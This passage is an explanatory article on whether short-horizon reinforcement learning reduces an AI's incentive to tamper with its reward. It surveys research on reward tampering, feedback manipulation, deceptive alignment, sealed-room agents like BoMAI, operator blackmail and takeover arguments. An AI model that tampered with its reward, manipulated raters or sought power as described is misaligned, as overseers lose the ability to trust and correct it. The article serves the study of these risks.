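# Myopic AI systems and whether short-horizon reinforcement learning limits tampering incentives

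## What do reward tampering, training horizon and myopia mean?

A myopic AI system is one that pursues only near-term results, or one whose training counted only near-term results. Designers commonly train a system by giving its behaviour a numerical score, called reward, and adjusting the system towards whatever scores well. A capable system can sometimes raise its score without doing the intended work by interfering with the scoring, which researchers call reward tampering. It might alter the program that computes the reward, mislead the sensors that supply the program's data, or influence the person who assigns the scores. Many researchers expect a short-sighted system to have less reason to tamper, because most tampering has an immediate downside and a delayed benefit. How far that holds depends on whether the training or the resulting system is short-sighted, and on how the training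 counts time.

### States, steps and discounted reward

The argument about tampering comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by acting and receiving reward. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The new state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase reward.

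*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the model with a small grid, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them. At every moment, its reward is the number of diamonds in a marked goal area minus the number of rocks there. The state is the position of the agent and of every object, and the actions are the moves in each direction. A good policy moves the diamonds into the goal area and leaves the rocks outside.

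A step is one action by the agent, and it ends when a reward arrives or when the environment gives a response that the agent could use to choose its next action. This definition comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a training method that combines a short horizon with an overseer's far-sighted approval. For a chatbot, a step is usually one whole reply, however long. An episode is the series of steps over which training adds up reward, such as one attempt at the grid, one conversation or one programming task.

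Reinforcement learning does not normally aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, a weighted sum of the present reward and the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … (up to the last step of the episode)

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. Because an action's consequences are rarely certain, training uses the expected value of this sum.

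Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or wait three steps and collect 10. With a discount factor of γ, the delayed reward is worth 10γ³. That is 7.29 when γ is 0.9 and 1.25 when γ is 0.5, so waiting is better in both cases. When γ is below about 0.46, the agent does better to take the single point. The discount factor therefore determines how far ahead a reward can be and still affect the choice. As a rule of thumb, the discount weights in a long episode add up to about 1/(1 − γ), which gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 steps for γ = 0.9.

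At γ = 0, only the first term, r₀, remains. A designer can get the same result by setting the horizon to 1, which cuts the sum off after one step. The best policy then takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Computer scientists call such a policy greedy, and it can perform poorly. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent at γ = 0 gains nothing from walking towards a diamond or pushing it most of the way. One action scores better than the others only when a single push would move the diamond into the goal area. This is why people who build reinforcement learning systems seldom set γ to 0, and why "myopic" was a term of criticism in their field before anyone considered it a safety property.

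The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count towards the evaluation of an action during training. After the agent takes an action, the training algorithm estimates the return that followed and makes the action more likely if the return was better than expected. With a long horizon, a reward near the end of an episode reinforces actions near the beginning, whereas with a horizon of 1 it reinforces only the action that immediately produced it.

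The optimisation horizon is different from the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes for leading models. METR's figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for it. It describes what a finished model can do, while the optimisation horizon describes how developers trained it, and neither determines the other. A model whose training scored one reply at a time might write, in a single reply, a program that would take a person an afternoon. A grid agent trained over episodes of several hundred moves may never do anything that would take a person more than a minute. As Farquhar and colleagues note, a policy produced by short-sighted optimisation can still work over long stretches, much as language models that learned only to predict the next word write coherent paragraphs. The two horizons can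 lengthen together, because developers who want models to complete longer tasks may well train them on longer tasks, but a long METR time horizon is not in itself evidence of long-horizon training.

### Reward tampering and other reward hacking

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two rewards where the textbook model has one. The intended reward encourages the task the designer has in mind, and the observed reward is the number the agent receives. The reward process produces the observed reward. It typically contains a reward function, usually a computer program that turns information about the state into a number; a way to collect that information, such as a camera; and often a way for a user to correct the function as the work goes on. Any of these can differ from what the designer intended.

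Reward hacking is the general term for getting high reward through behaviour that the designer would not want. Much of it leaves the reward process untouched. If the designer of the grid had given a point each time a diamond entered the goal area, instead of counting the diamonds there, an agent with room to walk round the diamond could collect points by pushing it in and out until the episode ended. The program would run as written and the sensors would be accurate, but the designer would have written a bad rule. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming the reward function and distinguish it from reward tampering, in which the agent inappropriately influences the reward process itself.

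Their example of tampering with the reward function adds three special squares to the grid. Two of them control the rewards for diamonds and rocks, and each switches its value between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on it. The user is on the third square, and visiting it sets the values the designer intends, +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock. At the start, the program wrongly rewards rocks and not diamonds. The designer expects the agent to visit the user, receive the correction and then collect diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that plays optimally instead sets both values to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area. In a room with one diamond and two rocks, this raises the maximum reward per time step from 1 under the intended settings to 3.

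Researchers often call the direct form of this wireheading, after experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains. Everitt and colleagues recount that the rats forgot to eat and sleep. In software, some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score.

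An agent can also falsify the input to the reward function, even when the function itself is correct and unaltered. In another version of the grid, the reward function's input shows only the squares around the agent, as if through a camera that the agent carries. The agent can add pictures of diamonds to that view by visiting certain squares, like taping photographs in front of the lens. If it covers the view with false diamonds and then walks to the goal area, the reward function computes the reward as if the goal area were full of diamonds. Another example is a hypothetical self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived. Everitt and colleagues also list a real case, in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand where a human viewer would mistakenly think it had done so.

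When people supply the reward, they are part of the process too. Everitt and colleagues describe a robot that learns from its user whether to gather rocks or diamonds, and that finds rocks easier to collect. It asks the user a loaded question, promising a luxurious afterlife to people who choose rocks. The user chooses rocks, and the robot's model of what the user wants now favours rocks. They call this feedback tampering and classify it as reward function tampering, because the user's answers train the reward function. They suggest that a social network could do something similar by slowly changing its users' tastes until they liked whatever it showed them, but they label this case only "possibly real".

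Whether an act is tampering depends partly on how the designer views the environment. In the grid, the squares that hold the values of rocks and diamonds are otherwise ordinary. They are a reward function only because the designer treats them as one, and standing on them is tampering only because the designer assumed that the agent would not. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can identify tampering from a Markov decision process alone, without also specifying which part of the world is the reward function and what conditions the designer took for granted.

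The line between gaming and tampering is blurred when the judges are human. Language models sometimes agree with what a user already believes instead of saying what is true, which researchers call sycophancy. A flattering reply that exploits a rater's existing taste looks like gaming, while a reply that gives the rater a false belief about the work, or changes the rater's standard for marking it, looks like tampering. Many replies could do some of both, and an observer could not tell from the score alone which had happened.

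Tampering also has to be possible where the learning takes place. Everitt and colleagues point out that the problem arises when the agent acts in the same environment that contains the reward process. The clearest case is online learning, where an agent collects reward and updates its policy as it works.

The argument about short horizons depends on another distinction, which applies to all of these cases. Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking single-step when one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. They call it multi-step when the strategy is spread over several steps, at least two of which are necessary for the high return while neither would be enough alone. Tampering can take either form. The altered grid is a multi-step case. Rocks already count +1 at the start, so the agent has to switch the diamond's value. Switching it earns nothing while the goal area is empty,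 and pushing a diamond there while diamonds still count −1 loses a point. A misleading reply that a rater reads and marks on the spot is a single-step case, even if it took the model thousands of words.

### Four meanings of "myopic"

In alignment writing, the term "myopia" dates from 2019. Evan Hubinger, in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the current question and gives no thought to long-term consequences. He was interested in deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can later act on different goals. Such a system must have something to gain from cooperating now and defecting later, and he argued that a myopic agent does not. Abram Demski took up the idea a month later in *Partial Agency* (2019) and tried to define it precisely in *Defining Myopia* (2019).

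Demski did not fully succeed. One reader complained of being more confused about the term after reading the second post than before. Demski replied about five months later that he had been using "myopia" to point at a cluster of related things and thought any definition, including his own, was premature. The term is still used somewhat loosely. LessWrong's *Myopia*, the reference page on the forum where most of this discussion took place, defines it as short-sightedness in planning and decision-making, which describes how a system thinks. The page then gives the extreme case as an agent that considers only immediate rewards, which describes what the system is trying to achieve. The term has at least four meanings in current use, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

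Demski calls an objective with a horizon of one step "absolute" myopia. He imagines a table of weights that records how much each decision should value each reward. Under absolute myopia, the decision at step 5 gives weight 1 to the reward at step 5 and weight 0 to all the others. This is the γ = 0 case again. Suppose that at every step the agent could give up 1 point of its present reward to add 3 points to the next one. An agent that always did this would be 2 points better off at every step after the first. An absolutely myopic agent never does it, because no single decision gains by it. Demski treats this failure of successive decisions to cooperate as close to the essence of myopia. He doesn't regard it as a defect, because designers sometimes want it. A forecaster, for example, should not skew today's forecast to make tomorrow's easier.

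A horizon of one step does not limit how much can happen within the step. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Demski remarked that a system with a horizon of one second would use up all the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the remaining half. The designer has to make the step too short or too confined for this, and Demski asked how short would be short enough. When a language model's step is one reply, there is little room for such behavior if the reply is text for one reader, but more if it contains a program that a computer runs before anyone assigns the reward.

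**An objective that stops at the end of the episode** gives full weight to every later reward in the same episode and none to anything beyond it. Demski lists this as "episodic" myopia and admits that he had earlier conflated it with the absolute kind. The two are the same when an episode lasts one step, but they differ greatly when it lasts longer. An agent whose episode is a two-day software project may have a strong incentive to spend the first hour weakening the tests that will decide its score on the second evening. It is myopic only in having no incentive to prepare for the next project. Arguments about tampering that assume a one-step horizon therefore do not carry over to a system that is myopic in this sense.

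**Myopic cognition** is a property of the trained system, unlike the two objectives above, which belong to the training. A system with myopic cognition does not choose its actions for the sake of their later effects. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), which Hubinger co-wrote, separates training from cognition by using "reward" for what the training environment gives out and "utility" for whatever the trained agent is internally trying to maximise. Training that is myopic about reward may produce a system that is myopic about utility, but does not guarantee one. According to the post, nobody yet has a precise account of what myopic cognition is.

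Any precise definition of myopia should allow a myopic system to predict far ahead, as long as it acts only for near-term results. A model that predicts the next move in a recorded chess game does better if it works out how the players would respond to each other several moves later. It looks ahead to improve its current prediction and does not aim for any particular result of the game. Conversely, a system that rarely plans may still have a fixed habit that pays off much later, because long-horizon training reinforced it.

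**Consequence-blind training** is some writers' term for training on data that the model's actions do not affect. The main case is learning from a fixed set of examples, each with its correct answer attached. The model's output on one example does not change the next, and only the match between output and answer counts, so the model cannot score better by changing the world. This is stricter than a horizon of one step, where an action's immediate effects still count towards the reward, including its effect on a rater who reads it.

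In *Partial Agency*, Demski explains why such training would give manipulation little support even if the model could somehow affect later examples. Suppose a neural network could make a later question much easier by answering an earlier one slightly worse. Training would penalise the patterns in the network that produced the worse answer. When the easy question arrived, training would strengthen the patterns that answered it well, which need not be the patterns that made it easy. The manipulating patterns would therefore receive the penalty but only a share of the reward, and should weaken over time. Demski allowed that manipulation could persist if the same patterns happened both to manipulate and to benefit. Reinforcement learning works differently, because it deliberately credits an action with rewards that come later. Demski labelled the post as very rough intuition and asked whether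 anyone could make the argument formal.

Hubinger wanted a similar property in the trained system itself. In a comment on *Defining Myopia*, he distinguished agents with objectives about the state of the world, about their own experience, and about only their output, regardless of its effects. He thought safety would probably require the third kind, since an absolutely myopic agent could still choose a prediction because announcing it would make it come true.

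Consequence-blindness depends on the training set-up and can be lost. Once the training text includes text that earlier versions of the model wrote, the data are no longer independent of how models behave. In the discussion of *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai raised the more exotic possibility that a sufficiently capable model might produce an output that exploits a flaw in the computer it is training on and overwrites the stored answer or the recorded error. Hubinger replied that he would be very surprised to see this, because a model would need a complicated picture of its own machinery before it could have such a goal. Even so, the assumption that a model's actions do not affect its training data is an assumption about the hardware as well as the algorithm.

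### Where common kinds of training fall

Developers of language models use several kinds of training, often one after another on the same model. In next-word pretraining, a model learns to predict each successive token, usually a word or part of a word, in a huge body of existing text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes replies, and training moves it towards those that people prefer, or that a second model trained on people's ratings predicts they would prefer. The simplest version scores one reply at a time. Multi-turn reinforcement learning scores a whole exchange, so a good result late in a conversation also reinforces what the model wrote earlier. Outcome-rewarded training on long tasks lets the model take many actions, such as editing files and running commands, and then bases the reward on the result, such as whether a program passes its tests.

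| Kind of training | Horizon of one step? | Stops at the end of the episode? | Consequence-blind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word pretraining | Nearly: each prediction has its own score, but the passage shapes the model's internal work as a whole | Yes; the episode corresponds to one passage of text | Yes, if no model-written text is in the data |
| RLHF on single replies | Yes, if a whole reply counts as one step | Yes; the episode is one reply | No; the reward depends on how a rater or rating model responds |
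| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | No; later turns count | Yes; the episode is the conversation | No |
| Outcome-rewarded training on long tasks | No; the result reinforces early actions | Yes; the episode is the task | No |

The entry for pretraining includes the word "nearly" because some of a current language model's computation at each word helps predict words further ahead. When a model processes a word, it stores intermediate results that it can use when it reaches later words, and training tunes those results for the later predictions too. For example, on reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model may already retrieve the tower's location, which doesn't help predict that the next word is "is". This is a kind of foresight, but it gives the model no incentive to choose a word that makes the following ones easier to predict, because the training text already fixes the following words.

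The horizon of RLHF on single replies depends on what counts as a step. A model writes a reply word by word, and a score at the end reinforces every word, including the first, so if each word is a step, the horizon is as long as the reply. Most discussion of myopia counts the whole reply as one action, because nothing in the outside world responds until the reply is complete. The horizon is then 1, but the reward still depends on a judge who reads the reply, so the model can influence the judge within a single reply. RLHF on single replies does give a model as little to gain from long-run effects as any reinforcement learning can.

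All four kinds of training, including the one with the longest tasks, are myopic in the episodic sense because the reward stops at the end of each task. This kind of myopia therefore indicates very little about whether a model would tamper during a task. The kind of training also doesn't establish whether the finished model has myopic cognition. That depends on what the model learned, and researchers have to look for it in the model's behaviour or internal workings.

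## Why would a short horizon remove the incentive to tamper?

Tampering usually takes effort that an agent could have spent on its task, and the extra reward comes afterwards. An agent with a short horizon counts the reward it loses by diverting that effort, but not the extra reward that comes later.

Suppose an agent can pause its work to alter its reward function. It loses 1 point during the pause and gains an extra 0.2 points at every later step. Without discounting, it breaks even after five later steps and is 0.2 points ahead after six. Tampering therefore increases its total reward only if at least seven steps count, including the present one. An agent trained on total reward over five steps gets more by continuing to work, even if it knows how to tamper and nobody would notice.

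Discounting has a similar effect. If the steps never end, the later gains are worth 0.2γ + 0.2γ² + 0.2γ³ + …, which equals 0.2γ/(1 − γ). That is 0.8 points when γ is 0.8, less than the 1 point the agent gives up to tamper, and 1.8 points when γ is 0.9. The agent breaks even at γ = 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

More generally, let c be the immediate cost, g the gain at each later step, and H the number of steps that count, including the present one. Tampering pays only when

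g(γ + γ² + … + γ^(H−1)) > c

Without discounting, this becomes (H − 1)g > c. With discounting and endless steps, it becomes γ > c/(c + g). If the attempt might fail, g is the expected gain, so a 50% chance of success in the example raises the threshold from 0.83 to about 0.91. Delay also raises the threshold, to about 0.92 if the gains don't begin until ten steps after the tampering.

The threshold falls as the gain from tampering grows. An agent that could add 100 points to every later step for the same cost would tamper at any γ above 1/101, or about 0.01. A low discount factor therefore discourages tampering for small gains but may not deter an agent that could take full control of its reward. At γ = 0 or H = 1, the left-hand side is zero however large the gain, so any immediate cost makes tampering worse than not tampering.

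If tampering doesn't change the present reward, a one-step agent's objective neither encourages nor discourages it. If tampering raises the present reward, as a misleading reply to a rater can, then c, the present reward lost by tampering, is negative and a shorter horizon doesn't help. It may even do harm, because a one-step agent also ignores later penalties, such as being shut down once somebody notices.

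*Open Problems with Myopia* describes deception as giving up reward now for reward later, so the argument that a short horizon removes the incentive to tamper also applies to deception, provided that the system itself is short-sighted.

### Control incentives

Nobody knows the values of c and g for a real system, but researchers don't need them to work out which parts of the world an agent could gain by controlling. They can instead draw a causal influence diagram, which has a node for the agent's decision, nodes for the quantities that make up its objective, and nodes for other features of the world, such as the state at each step. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

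An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher on its objective by controlling that quantity. On the diagram, this requires a path of arrows from the decision, through the quantity, to some part of the objective. Without the first part of the path the agent can't affect the quantity, and without the second it has nothing to gain by doing so. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, one such path runs from the agent's move, through the switch that sets the value of a diamond, to the rewards for the diamonds the agent collects later.

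Farquhar and colleagues use this idea to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with their method, MONA, in which the agent maximises only its present reward plus an overseer's approval of its present action. They prove in Theorem 3.1 that an ordinary agent, when it chooses an action, has a control incentive over the states and rewards of the present step and every later step in the episode. A MONA agent has one over the present state, reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward.

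The proof traces the arrows in a causal diagram. An ordinary agent's objective includes every later reward. Its present action affects later states, which affect those rewards, so it has an incentive to control those states. A MONA agent can affect later states just as much, and they still determine later rewards, but the objective for its present action excludes those rewards, so it has no incentive to control the states that lead to them. This depends on the overseer giving approval without seeing what the action leads to. If the overseer waited for the consequences, later states would affect the present score, and the incentive to control them would return.

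This result is attractive partly because it doesn't depend on anyone detecting the tampering. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward to discourage it, which fails if the overseer can't recognise the behaviour as bad. The theorem applies even to an agent that knows of an undetectable way to tamper, as long as the benefit arrives at a later step.

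The theorem does not rule out manipulation of the current source of approval. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent still has an incentive to do this, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. The theorem also shows only that the agent has no reason to set up later tampering, not that it has a reason to avoid doing so. Farquhar and colleagues add that opaque strategies will probably carry extra costs, which amounts to assuming that c is greater than zero.

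### A sealed room

A one-step horizon severely restricts what an agent can learn. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) instead let their agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), plan over a whole episode, but restricted what it could affect before the episode ended. BoMAI is myopic only in that it ignores rewards after the current episode, so its safety also depends on the physical set-up.

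BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Its only actions are short texts on a screen. The operator reads each one, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. When someone presses the button that opens the door, the computer first ends the episode and records a reward of 0 for every step that remains. The operator can leave only after that. The next episode begins when an operator returns and starts it.

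Suppose BoMAI could gain power in the outside world by persuading the operator to run a program at home. The program can't run until the operator leaves, and by then BoMAI has received every reward it is trying to maximise, so it has nothing to gain from the plan. In an influence diagram, no path runs from its actions through the outside world to a reward in the same episode. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious, meaning that it doesn't seek arbitrary power, and they argue that it would remain so even if it knew everything.

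BoMAI can still learn from all its past episodes, because limiting the reward it maximizes to one episode doesn't limit the experience it learns from. It keeps a large set of possible world models, updates their probabilities with new evidence, and plans each episode with the most probable one. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. This is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of the mentor taking over shrinks towards zero and that, in the limit of many episodes, BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

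The safety proof is harder because BoMAI acts on its beliefs and has to learn how its room works. The operator's reward is stored in the computer's memory, and BoMAI might come to believe that its true reward is whatever that memory cell holds, including any value someone gives it later. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process that would change the cell after the door opened. If nobody has tampered with the memory, this belief fits all of BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one does. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring influence diagram doesn't guarantee reassuring behaviour, and this applies equally to Theorem 3.1.

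Cohen and colleagues' solution is to make BoMAI favour models that need little memory to predict what happens within an episode. The initial probability of a model is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory it uses during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. A model of the sealed room can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens and simulate the outside events afterwards. A model in which outside events change the episode's rewards must also track those events during the episode, which should take more memory. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. They prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI will eventually use only benign models approaches 1.

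Several assumptions carry these results:

- The true world and the mentor's true way of choosing actions must be among the possibilities that BoMAI considers. This makes the design hopelessly impractical, because BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign must use more memory than the true model. Cohen and colleagues don't prove this. Their empirical support is that, among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard of simple games and control tasks, memory use rose with the size of the environment.
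- The room must really be sealed, and nobody may have tampered with the computer.

The theorem also holds only "eventually", so it doesn't cover BoMAI's behaviour before it settles on benign models. Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument for that period. They expect BoMAI to learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it understands the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans.

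BoMAI can still influence the operator, who is inside the room. It has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable, because designers can keep adjusting a system whose deceptions don't threaten the outside world. They take more seriously the possibility that BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless it received a high reward. It wouldn't care enough about the outside world to call off the threat. They reply that BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent this by leaving the room and doing nothing.

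### Far-sighted agents and power

Cohen and colleagues present BoMAI as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals are likely to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. An agent could use such power to control its own reward process. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

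Turner and colleagues define the power of a state roughly as the average return an optimal agent could obtain from it, taken over many possible reward functions. A state that leaves many options open tends to have more power than one that leaves few. They prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries, because shutdown rules out most of what the agent could otherwise do. When an agent maximises its average reward over the long run, its optimal policy tends to lead it to the part of the environment with more possible final states.

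A small example shows how an agent's horizon affects its choices. An agent can go through one door and stay in a single room forever, or go through another into a hallway that leads to three rooms, where it can choose one and stay. Suppose a designer picks the reward for each place independently and at random from the same range. A very far-sighted agent cares about where it ends up, so it chooses the hallway whenever the best of the four rooms is one of the three beyond it, which happens three times in four. An agent with a horizon of one step compares only the reward in the single room with the reward in the hallway, so it chooses the hallway half the time, however many rooms the hallway leads to.

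This result describes tendencies across all possible reward functions, but developers don't choose theirs at random. It also concerns optimal policies, which training may not find. Still, it supports the claim that a long horizon gives an agent reasons to gain control that have little to do with its particular task, whereas a one-step agent has no use for options it can exercise only later.

### An argument that advanced agents will intervene in their own reward

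*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to tampering. It argues that an agent can never tell from its reward whether its goal is the good outcome the reward was meant to signal or the arrival of the signal itself.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained the argument using a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards equally well as the number on the box or as the number the camera sees. To find out which is right, it can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the explanation the designers intended. The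 agent's best long-term plan is then to control what the camera sees and prevent anyone from ever interfering, which could include taking over the world.

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen examined one by one in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022).

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person | Narrow tasks that an agent can master without working out where reward comes from |
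| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Agents with a deliberately pessimistic design |
| It isn't strongly biased towards the explanation of reward that its designers intended | A program that has only ever encountered chess |
| It can test the competing explanations cheaply | Agents with short horizons |
| It can probably achieve whatever nobody can rule out in theory, if it has enough possible actions | Agents in sealed rooms, such as BoMAI |
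| It can probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible | Agents that are no more capable than people |

A short horizon undermines the fourth assumption because an experiment takes time. If an experiment uses up one step of work, the agent loses a fifth of its total reward when five steps count but only a thousandth when a thousand do. An agent with a short horizon also has little time to use what it learns. In Hear This Idea, Cohen gives the example of an agent that considers one explanation a billion times more likely than another and cares only about its next five rewards, so it shouldn't bother to check. He wrote in the essay that reinforcement learning on a language model may not be particularly dangerous if the model is myopic and receives its reward immediately, but that this would be because of the myopia.

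Cohen, Hutter and Osborne list myopia among several remedies they have concerns about. One of Cohen's own concerns is that many people and organisations will want agents that plan for the long term, and won't choose a short horizon unless they are specifically trying to avoid this problem. In the essay, he considered very advanced agents whose developers weren't trying to avoid the problem. He gave a 30% chance that the fourth assumption would fail for at least 30% of those agents, but only a 3% chance that it would fail for at least 90%. He described these figures as deliberately optimistic.

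Nobody knows how long a horizon is safe. Cohen said in the interview that he found it hard to imagine an agent doing great harm for reward over the next hour, but that longer horizons made him nervous. Designers also need a physical device to mark the end of the hour. An agent that could break this clock might go on collecting reward, so designers should ask how long breaking it would take, which may be much less time than seizing power would. BoMAI has a similar weakness, since its safety depends on the mechanism that ends the episode when the door opens.

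### Whether trained systems pursue reward

All these arguments treat an agent as something that tries to maximise reward. Alex Turner, who also led the work on power, disputed this in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He argued that reward is a signal that a training algorithm uses to strengthen the computations that came before it. The trained system need not want the signal or know that it exists. A robot rewarded for sorting parcels might end up caring about sorted parcels, or it might just acquire useful habits. An interviewer on Hear This Idea compared training to breeding dogs, where the breeder keeps choosing the best performers but the dogs never learn that they were selected. Turner also pointed to people, who learn partly through reward signals in the brain but mostly don't devote their lives to maximising them.

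Cohen's main reply is that some tasks can't be done well without trying to get reward. To do well at a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each, an agent has to guess what raises the score in each new game, test its guesses and act on the results, which he argues is the same as deliberately pursuing reward. An agent that has learned to do this in new games should discover that it works elsewhere too. He accepts that a chess program could play superbly while caring only about winning, because it would have no serious alternative explanation of its reward. He also argues that people have many innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that didn't come from reinforcement learning, so their indifference to reward signals is weak evidence about agents whose goals all come from reward.

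Cohen's reply is most convincing for an agent that sees its score and has to learn its goal as it works. A chatbot usually doesn't see its training reward while it writes a response, although it may see related evidence, such as a user's thanks or a software test result. The video-game example also doesn't show that an agent would pursue reward in familiar settings, where it could rely on goals and habits it already had. Cohen expects that it would, but this is a prediction about how learned behaviour generalises, and only evidence from trained systems can settle it.

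A weaker version of the argument for short horizons holds even if Turner is right. The inequality between tampering's immediate loss and its later gains then describes which behaviour training strengthens, rather than the system's goals. If an agent with a one-step horizon tries tampering during training, it loses reward immediately and gets no credit for the later gains, so training makes it less likely to tamper again. With a long horizon, the later gains can make further tampering more likely.

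A system could also interfere with its reward process for reasons other than wanting reward. Turner's post includes a remark by Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want control of the button that delivers its reward, if only to stop training from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. A system with myopic cognition wouldn't have that motive, because it depends on caring about the future, but a system with long-term goals could have it even if its training had never counted reward beyond a single step.

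## Can short-horizon training produce a system that acts for the long run?

A system trained with a discount factor of zero can still give up immediate reward for better results later. This may happen because the training set-up contains a second selection process that works over a longer period than the learner's horizon. It may also happen because the trained system acquires goals that extend beyond the period over which training counted reward.

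### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, investigated the training set-up for learners that change their own future inputs. Suppose designers score a news recommender on how accurately it predicts what readers will click. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience, for instance by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to guess. Krueger and colleagues call such a change auto-induced distributional shift. It isn't always bad. A collision-warning system changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose.

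They say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner that would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden from one that would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn or another incentive is stronger.

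In these terms, setting γ to 0 is an attempt to hide the long-run incentives. They remain because the learner's actions still affect its later rewards, and changing the learning algorithm can reveal them even if the reward function stays the same. As with control incentives, hiding an incentive to change people's preferences doesn't give the learner a reason to protect those preferences.

### Adding an outer loop to a myopic learner

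Krueger and colleagues built two environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call them unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on individual parts of a program. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the previous one:

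| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a whole point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, while one that always defects averages −½. With a discount factor γ above ½, cooperation is the better policy. At γ = 0 the agent should always defect, which is what the designers want in this test. Cooperation stands for any sacrifice of present reward that improves the agent's future, so an agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

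The other environment is a prediction task with no explicit reward for later effects. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, if it predicts above 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero at the next step and therefore easy to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number, and a learner fails to the extent that it accepts this error to make the second number easier to predict.

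Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests almost every time. In the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with γ set to 0. They then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel to find good settings, such as the learning rate. Every T steps, it ranks the learners, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies all the learners' settings. The copies include what the best learners have learned as well as their settings.

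With this outer loop, many of the learners failed, even though their own horizon was still one step and the reward was unchanged. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and found more failures when the population was large and the interval short. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

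The outer loop can count later benefits of cooperation that each learner's own training ignores, but this can't be the whole explanation, because learners also failed when T was 1 and the outer loop used the reward from a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it probably receives 0, while a habitual defector receives −½. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator, even though the cooperator would have received more on that step by defecting.

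Two further experiments separated these explanations. When Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE as the outer loop to maximise total reward over the last T steps, agents learned to cooperate only if T was greater than 1, which fits the explanation based on a longer period. They also tested Q-learning without an outer loop. A Q-learning agent estimates the reward that follows each action and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. Their agent had γ = 0 and acted at random 10% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its actions, most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, so it overestimated the reward from cooperating.

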